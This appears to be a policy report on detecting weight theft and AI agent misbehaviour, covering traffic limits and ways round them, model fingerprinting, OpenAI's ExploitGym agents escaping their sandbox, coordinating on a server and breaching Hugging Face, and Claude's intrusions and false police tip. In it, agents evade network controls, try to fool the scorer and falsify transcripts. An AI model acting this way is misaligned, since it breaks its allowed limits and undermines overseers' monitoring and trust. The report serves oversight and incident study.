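*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest risk assessment, describes an incident in which such records were missing. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a group of linked computers) with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agent made an honest mistake but can't confirm this.

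Copying weights deletes nothing, so no deletion would have revealed a thief on that cluster. Anthropic might still have detected the theft through its ordinary security logs, since the gap was in its monitoring of AI agents.

### How long the copying takes

The files are large, which gives the developer some time. If a model has N weights, each takes B bytes, and the connection carries r bits per second, the transfer takes:

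t = 8NB / r

The 8 is there because a byte is 8 bits. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so the table also gives times for a three-terabyte model.

| Speed | 1 terabyte | 3 terabytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 6.7 hours |
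| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.8 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 28 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 278 days |

Data centres have very fast connections, so without a speed limit a thief could finish copying a model's weights before anyone reads the first alert. Anthropic therefore limits how fast data can leave its sensitive environments.

The limit only helps if somebody uses the extra time to look for the transfer. Suppose the developer has a 20% chance of noticing the transfer on each day it continues. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief finishes in 2.2 hours, and the chance of noticing in time is about 2%. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes about nine days, and the chance rises to about 87%.

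That second number is probably too high because it is calculated as if each day brought an independent 20% chance of detection. If the monitoring misses the transfer on Monday because the server isn't sending its logs, it will miss it on Tuesday for the same reason. A slower transfer also stands out less from normal traffic.

Catching the thief late is still useful, because a thief cut off on day eight has most of the weights but not a working model. However, a thief with a lot of computing power might be able to retrain the missing parts.

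### Ways around a traffic limit

The thief can shrink the files before copying them out. Rounding each weight from 8 bits to 4 halves the transfer time, to 4.6 days at 10 megabits per second, and usually makes the model only somewhat worse.

A thief can also send the weights out through several servers at once. If the limit applies to each server separately, ten servers sending at 10 megabits per second each can get a terabyte out in 22 hours, so the developer also needs a limit on the total across servers.

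But a limit on total outgoing traffic has to be high enough to let the model's answers through. Suppose the 2,000 servers produce a trillion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each. That is 4 terabytes of text, or an average of 370 megabits per second. A thief sending 10 megabits per second would add less than 3%, which could easily go unnoticed amid the daily variation in traffic.

Combining the two limits works much better. Each server in this example sends about 0.2 megabits of text per second, so the developer could cap each one at 1 megabit per second without affecting most customers. Stealing the weights through one server would then take 93 days, and the thief would have to control about 93 servers to finish in a day.

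Some transfers have to be fast, however, because developers move whole models between data centres and to the clouds of companies such as Amazon and Google. If a thief takes over one of these routes, the limit may not apply. Anthropic blocks anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter, which should help. But it expects the problem to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

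A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and a thumb-sized drive can hold a terabyte. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common.

Other valuable secrets are too small for any traffic limit to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to attack the techniques and know-how that make models better. Some of this knowledge can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

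Anthropic hasn't published the speed its own traffic limit allows. It has also redacted caveats about six of its ten main security controls without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limit has exceptions. Hiding these details from attackers is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from doing the calculation above with real numbers.

### Traces of a stolen model

A developer that misses the theft might still recognise the stolen model later by its fingerprint, a feature that identifies a model as copied or derived from another.

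One kind of fingerprint is in the weights. Models trained separately have unrelated weights, while further training usually changes most of a model's weights only slightly. An investigator who obtains a suspicious file can therefore compare it with the original, and a close match is strong evidence of copying. However, a thief is unlikely to hand over the file.

Developers can also fingerprint a model by training it to give a set answer to a secret prompt, such as replying "ladder heliotrope" to a particular string of nonsense. They can then test a suspicious model just by sending it the prompt and checking for that answer.

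Further training can erase these answers, but the fingerprint can still work after losing most of them. Suppose the developer plants 100 secret prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering each correctly. If the thief's further training erases 95 of the answers, the stolen model will still get five right. An unrelated model would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of getting five or more right, so the developer could be nearly certain of the match.

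The calculation assumes the thief isn't trying to remove the fingerprint. A thief who expects one can filter out nonsense prompts, or train the model to treat them all alike. A more thorough thief could train a new model on the stolen model's answers. The new weights would have no relation to the old ones, and the planted answers would probably be lost, because the thief wouldn't know which prompts produce them. But this takes far more work than running the stolen copy, and the new model may well be worse.

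A resemblance between two models is weak evidence that one was made from the other's stolen weights. A model that writes like Claude, or even calls itself Claude, may just have been trained on Claude's answers, as several Chinese models apparently were.

The bigger problem is that the developer may never be able to send the stolen model a prompt. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief would gain little by selling public access to a stolen model, because even a state such as Russia lacks the hardware to compete with OpenAI on price. Banerjee allows for exceptions, such as a model that nobody else sells. A government that wanted the model for hacking would have even less reason to let strangers use it.

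Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes an "inference verification" prototype that checks whether answers from the company's own servers come from a specific set of weights. This solves a different problem from fingerprinting. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare and harmless glitch. These checks could expose an attacker who secretly altered or replaced a model, but not one who copied it, because copying leaves the original unchanged.

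### Which attackers the developers claim to stop

Much of the debate about weight security uses terms from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues looked at how different kinds of attacker could steal weights and what it would take to stop them. They identified 38 distinct methods of attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They also defined five security levels:

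| Level | What the system can probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best state hackers |

RAND defines even SL5 cautiously, as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. Other researchers have since started to work out what SL5 would require, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is a first attempt at a standard for data centres. In an essay for the think tank IFP, researchers who worked on the RAND report proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

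Anthropic first applied its own standard, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). It claims that its weights are "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. The attackers it considers are criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies.

Anthropic's claim does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so an ordinary engineer could qualify.

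Until May 14, 2025, the policy excluded fewer people, explicitly naming only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change minor, but made it in the same month it put the standard into effect, so an outsider can reasonably suspect that the company couldn't meet the earlier version.

Anthropic doesn't claim that it would catch an employee or a foreign spy, but its logs cover both, as well as criminals, and it might catch either.

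In its August risk assessment, Anthropic went further, stating that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop state attackers who combine unknown software flaws in new ways. The company also expects weight theft to become more tempting as it makes the alternatives harder, for example by checking customers' identities and protecting its models from distillation. This seems right to me given the incentives, and it means success against the campaigns in the previous section could push some of the same organisations towards theft.

 

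Other developers have been less specific. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protections from about RAND's SL2 to about SL4, with the highest level for models that could do most AI research without people. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from that year lists security practices but doesn't state which attackers those practices should stop.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve such policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover much more than security, and a company can do more than it promises in writing. But the researchers also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them, which is a problem for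 weight theft because outsiders can't see it happen.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, puts the leading companies at about SL3 and calls this too low for models that could help with serious cyberattacks. As evidence of weak basic security, it cites several lapses at Anthropic that spring, including one in which unauthorised users reached the unreleased Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

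SL3 may even overstate Anthropic's security, because RAND's definition includes insiders and Anthropic excludes those with access to the weights. On the other hand, the essay notes that Anthropic already has one SL4 measure, which allows only approved software to run on employees' devices. Its traffic limit comes close to meeting another SL4 requirement, but Anthropic enforces the limit through the network, and SL4 requires hardware enforcement. This matters for detection because an intruder who takes over the network's controls might be able to switch off a limit set in software.

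Anthropic plans to strengthen many of its defences by July 1, 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks, which have no ordinary connection to the outside, would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its work, and it planned to start running models in isolated environments soon. Isolation would make theft harder to carry out and easier to notice, since almost any large outbound transfer would be suspicious.

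Anthropic can change these goals, which it describes as public targets, "not hard commitments". It also warns in its roadmap that it can't guarantee a particular level of protection against future attackers.

### Known leaks

Weights have leaked before. In early 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted a download link on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, a model called "miqu" appeared online. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, wrote on X that a customer's employee had leaked a watermarked copy of an older Mistral model.

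In both cases the developer had already shared the weights with outsiders, and the leaker posted them where anyone could find them. Neither case shows whether a developer would notice an intruder secretly copying a model kept in-house.

As of early December 2026, no leading developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a model's weights. The known breaches involve other material. In September 2026, after somebody offered its code for sale, Mistral denied that it had been hacked again. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the code looked much like material from a leak in May. Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, but not the model behind it.

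Companies don't always disclose the breaches they detect, either. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to have no ties to a government, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). The public learned of the breach the following year.

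### How much the lack of a known theft proves

For the public to hear about a theft, the developer usually has to notice it and then somebody has to disclose it. Let p be the probability that a theft has happened, before considering the lack of reports. Let d be the chance that the developer notices a theft, and c the chance that a theft it notices becomes public. If no theft has become public, the probability that one has happened is:

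p(1 − dc) / (1 − pdc)

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has stolen a leading model's weights. If developers notice half of all thefts, and half of those become public, the lack of a known case lowers the probability only to about 16%. If both rates are 90%, it falls below 5%. So the lack of a known case could be strong or weak evidence against theft, depending on how good developers are at noticing it, which nobody outside the companies knows.

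The chance of discovery also depends on the thief. A criminal who steals weights probably wants to sell them and has to advertise to find buyers. Someone who wants attention will post them online, as happened with LLaMA. The lack of a known case is therefore fairly good evidence that thefts like these haven't happened. It is much weaker evidence that no government has stolen a model, because an intelligence agency would keep the copy secret and is also better at hiding the transfer.

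## How long do intrusions and misuse go unnoticed?

Measurements of how long intrusions go unnoticed cover only those that were eventually discovered. Security firms have made such measurements for intrusions at ordinary companies for years. AI developers have only recently begun to publish similar records, and the most detailed ones concern break-ins by the developers' own AI agents.

### Detection lag at ordinary companies

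The break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). In 2015, the median was 146 days, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*.

The lag depends heavily on who the intruder is. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans got jobs as remote IT workers. These intruders resemble the state attackers and insiders that Anthropic leaves out of its main claim about protecting its model weights. By contrast, a criminal who wants a ransom has to contact the victim, so even a victim with poor security learns of the intrusion. Growth in this kind of crime probably explains some of the fall in the lag since 2015.

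Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outside organisation told them in another 34%, and in the remaining 14% they probably heard from the attacker.

The median lag before discovery was 9 days when victims detected the intrusion themselves and 25 days when they heard from someone else, according to a summary on longform.social. If a company finds an intruder on day three, no outsider can report that intruder on day 25, so outsiders mostly report intrusions that the company's own staff have already missed for a while. The longer lag therefore doesn't necessarily mean that outsiders are slow.

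Mandiant's figures also leave out intrusions that nobody found, so the true median is longer. Suppose intruders break into 100 companies and 70 eventually find out, with a median lag of 14 days. By day 14, only 35 of the 100 have found out. The median for all 100 is the day the fiftieth company finds out, which could be weeks later. If fewer than 50 ever find out, the median can't be calculated.

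For the same reason, a rising median can be a sign of better detection. A company that installs better tools and finds a spy who has been in its network for two years adds a very long case to the statistics. Google Cloud attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days to intruders who stay hidden for a long time, often on devices such as routers that lack the usual monitoring. That could mean more intruders are hiding this way, that Mandiant's clients are finding more of those who do, or both.

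Evidence can also be deleted before anyone notices an intrusion or misuse. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days at companies that kept logs for only 90, so investigators couldn't see how the intruders had got in. AI developers that delete unflagged text after 30 days have the same problem.

Mandiant's median covers intrusions, and no similar median exists for the misuse of AI models. Anthropic has published how long the stolen-key campaigns lasted, but not how long it took to notice them. The incident with the best public timeline happened inside OpenAI.

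### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, which was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. The agents could install software through an internal server running a program called Artifactory.

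Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and began leaving one another notes on the Artifactory server. They also used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have material that would help them, and broke into its systems between July 11 and July 13.

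Hugging Face's security staff detected and contained the intrusion themselves, according to the security company HiddenLayer. They recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers, dated July 9 to 13, from logs and other records. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents had carried it out.

OpenAI didn't know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. (Notes by Willison, a programmer who wrote up OpenAI's conference talk on the incident, put this contact a day earlier.)

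Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems. Agents were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, though this activity had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login details among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face again on July 20 and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its breach. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its evidence.

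OpenAI therefore discovered its part in the breach because some agents happened to attack OpenAI as well. Without that attack, Hugging Face might well have told OpenAI first, since it already had the server's name.

OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21 but took longer to establish how far the activity had spread. By July 30, it had disclosed that the agents had also got into accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). OpenAI had reported that all work with that family of internal models was shut down by July 23, but it then found another version of the model and shut it down on July 29.

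### How long OpenAI took

The lag depends on which event it is measured from. The table shows the number of days from each event to July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days until July 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 13 | An agent in training uses a leaked login token to search Hugging Face | 68 |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and staff notice around this time | 55 |
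| June 27 | An alert leads staff to the message board, but the evaluation continues | 23 |
| July 5 | A second alert leads staff to find that agents control Artifactory | 15 |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again after a rebuild | 12 |
| July 11 | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's internal systems | 9 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 4 |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises the alert that starts the investigation | 1 |

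OpenAI discovered the May 13 event only in its later investigation, and it has no evidence that the activity it found in May was part of the July breach. The agents had written their first file to the server on April 20, though staff would have learned very little from that file alone.

OpenAI took nine days to detect the intrusion, counted from the first theft of data. That is shorter than Mandiant's overall median of 14 days and matches the median for companies that detect an intrusion themselves. But OpenAI took nearly eight weeks if the count starts in late May, when staff first saw agents on the internet without permission.

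The nine-day figure is the fairest for comparing OpenAI with other companies, because Mandiant also counts from the intrusion. But it is a poor measure of OpenAI's monitoring as a whole, because it leaves out the six weeks in which staff had evidence that the agents were escaping. Those six weeks mattered more because OpenAI could still have prevented the breach during them.

### What happened to the earlier warnings

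In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and "instances of disallowed internet access". OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom the team told. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The June 27 alert was for a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for possible ways in. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

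This was an understandable mistake. A hacking evaluation constantly produces activity that looks like hacking, and most alerts about it have an innocent explanation. Once the responders had traced the sweep to an authorised test, they could easily have thought they had explained it. But they still hadn't explained why agents that were supposed to be isolated could communicate with one another.

Heavy use by the agents then knocked Artifactory offline on July 4. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so OpenAI took the server down, fixed the flaw and rebuilt it. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realize that the message board existed or that it was important, although their responders had found it eight days before.

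OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again.

Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI took the server down a week later, and the agents got out within about a day of the restart, using different flaws. To prevent the breach, somebody would have had to recognise that the agents were working together and would keep looking for a way out.

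On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got around the controls through Artifactory. OpenAI's account mentions no alert from the blocked attempt, or from anything else between July 8 and July 19, so apparently nobody noticed the attempt at the time.

The alert that finally led to the discovery came at 12:03 on July 19, but responders didn't begin shutting down the evaluation until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's systems. Some of these belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

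### What independent researchers could check

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the results.

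They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Many of the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, so a reviewer who had read a few of these transcripts on July 9 could easily have seen that something was wrong.

OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions to the agents' tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, on the mistaken assumption that the scorer would read them.

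In about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated, an agent succeeded in making it look in places as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. All the falsification they saw was on a small scale. OpenAI, however, states that none of the attempts at falsification it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be right if the logs correctly recorded what the agent typed while the agent's own machine ran something else, but neither account settles whether this happened. This matters for detection because a monitor that reads transcripts depends on their accuracy.

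Wijk and colleagues didn't check when OpenAI's staff noticed problems. Their work focused on July 7 to 13 and didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training. The detection record in the table therefore relies on OpenAI's own account, except for Hugging Face's public disclosure. The record is fairly embarrassing to OpenAI, so it is unlikely to overstate the company's failures by much, but it could leave out other missed warnings.

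OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they worried a report like theirs could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry influenced some judgement calls in drafting it, though they stand by their findings.

### Whether this would happen with deployed models

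These were internal tests in which OpenAI switched off safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the only publicly available model involved, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its products would have caught the behaviour, and it tested three of them after the incident. Its customer-facing classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk work on ExploitGym. Agents were less than a hundredth as likely to attack systems outside the task when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. A reviewing model, which checks an agent's riskier actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

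The classifier result is the least informative. ExploitGym tasks are hacking tasks, so a classifier that looks for hacking should flag them whether or not the agent stays in its sandbox. It would have prevented this incident by blocking the whole test. It wouldn't help when an agent starts from an ordinary task. In May, for example, an agent that needed linked files for a spreadsheet tried to break through Artifactory to get them.

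The hundredfold reduction is more impressive, though OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. If the reduction applied evenly, about 7 agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. But agents mostly joined because others had already built the message board and shared what they had found. Seven agents might have done this more slowly or not at all, and an experiment on single agents can't show which.

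The reviewing model's result is the most relevant to detection because it concerns the dangerous actions themselves. It is weaker evidence, however, because OpenAI chose to test the model on an incident the company already understood. The result also shows only that the model would have raised flags, and OpenAI already had flags on June 27 and July 5. In OpenAI's products, though, the reviewing model can block an action or ask the user to confirm it, so it relies less on staff understanding an alert.

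OpenAI had some advantages here that it lacks with customers. It owned all the agents, could read everything they wrote and faced no privacy limits or false identities. But its job was also harder in one way, because it had concentrated its monitoring of agents' reasoning on employees' coding work rather than on research tests. The case is good evidence that a developer can fail to understand a clear warning, but much weaker evidence of how quickly OpenAI catches a criminal who uses ChatGPT.

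### Anthropic's searches of its own records

In late July Anthropic halted its hacking evaluations and searched their transcripts for similar problems. It found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations while acting, at least at first, as though they were in a simulation. The test environment was supposed to be offline but was misconfigured. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, according to CyberScoop. In a third of Mandiant's cases, victims also learned of the intrusion from an outside party.

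That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

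The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, even though Anthropic had the transcript throughout. Anthropic found the case partly by accident, because someone asked for data for another reason.

The large search found all four known incidents again, but four cases are a small test. A search that catches half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so this one probably catches more than half. But a search that catches 70% would find all four about a quarter of the time, so four cases are too few to tell whether the search is good or excellent. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, which makes them easier to find than an incident it didn't know about.

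Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, reports further cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins.

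On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Claude filled in a police tip form as a witness who remembered seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't forbidden submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

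Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days after it was sent. The police had a copy in their records all that time, but the email that should have alerted them went to spam. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

A similar thing happened outside Anthropic when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with the model's safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the challenge in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model was supposed to have internet access in both this test and the Philadelphia one, so an alarm for unexpected connections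 would not have gone off.

### Which step failed

Sorting these cases by the step that failed helps show what would have shortened each delay. The delays for the May 26, June 27 and July 5 warnings end on July 20, and the other OpenAI delay ends with the alert on July 19.

| Step that failed | Case | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No known signal | Anthropic, break-in in January | About 7 months |
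| No known signal | Anthropic, police tip | 72 days |
| No known signal | OpenAI, internet access from July 8 | 11 days |
| Signal only partly understood | OpenAI, July 5 alert | 15 days |
| Signal not acted on | OpenAI, June 27 alert | 23 days |
| Not understood or not acted on | OpenAI, sighting in late May | 55 days |

Anthropic's two cases are the simplest. The company had complete records but was apparently not monitoring for this behaviour at the time, so more automated checks should help a lot.

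More checks would have helped OpenAI less before July 8, because it had already received two alerts and its own staff had seen the activity once. The June 27 responders understood a good deal of what they saw, so their failure was mainly one of judgement. On July 5 OpenAI understood that agents had taken over a server and acted firmly to repair it. It didn't address the agents' cooperation because the people in charge didn't know about it.

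### The remedies that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. It is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers.

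The 30-minute target covers only the time between the monitor's signal and the message to staff. An agent could misbehave for a month before a monitor recognised it, and OpenAI would still meet the target. OpenAI says that its present system would have caught the early activity and paged its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is more important than the target because it concerns how soon the monitor detects misbehaviour, but it comes from a test done in hindsight.

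The rule about pausing applies more directly to OpenAI's past incidents. On June 27 the alert was real and the responders knew its source, but the evaluation continued. Under the new rule, staff would have had to pause it unless they could show the alert was false. If the same time limits had applied on July 19, staff would have paused the agents by about 13:00, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

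Fast detection matters because the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several groups of servers. Human criminals have become faster too. Kutscher reports that the median time between one group breaking in and passing its access to another fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. He advises companies to treat even routine, low-impact alerts as urgent. The alert for the June 27 port sweep was of this kind.

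Following that advice could mean responding to many false alarms. If monitors checked a million agent runs a day and wrongly paged staff about 1 in 100,000 of them, staff would get ten false pages a day, or about 3,650 a year, and might see one real escape in that year. People tend to dismiss alarms more quickly after thousands of false ones, and a rule that requires proof within 30 minutes gives them another reason to decide that an alert is false. OpenAI's report gives no false alarm rate for its new monitors.

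OpenAI also plans to write down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who can decide to stop an evaluation. This would help in cases like the late-May sighting, which people made rather than a monitor. It should also make it less likely that responders know about something like the message board while their leaders don't.

Anthropic has chosen to rely less on human judgement in the first few minutes of an incident. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm ends one test run, which is less disruptive than interrupting a paying customer.

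This classifier probably wouldn't have stopped the false police tip, because Claude was supposed to be online and filled in an ordinary web form without probing or escaping from anything. Anthropic has therefore switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

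## What must developers report, and does the law require them to look?

Most of the public record of these break-ins comes from reports that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU require some disclosures. But the state laws don't require developers to report the theft of a model's weights unless somebody gets hurt, and they largely let developers decide how hard to look for incidents.

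### Who must report, to whom and how fast

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

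All three apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which fills in the details. The rules began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

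| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Clock starts | On discovering the incident | On a determination, or on facts that support a reasonable belief | On facts that support a reasonable belief | On becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
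| Contents | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, evidence, response; later the root cause |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
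| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to report. Smaller companies with frontier models have the same duty but face no civil penalty under these laws for ignoring it. The fines are also small for large companies. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, while the EU's is $300 million.

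The EU deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. The safety chapter of the Code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives companies two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company then updates its report at least every four weeks and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

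A state report can be as short as a paragraph. None of the three states asks when the company discovered the incident, which a regulator would need to know to measure how long detection took. A regulator can roughly estimate the discovery date from the filing date. If a company reports on June 10 that an incident happened on March 1, and it met California's deadline of 15 days from discovery, it discovered the incident 86 to 101 days after it happened.

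### Stolen weights and the four kinds of critical safety incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, as the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
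- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

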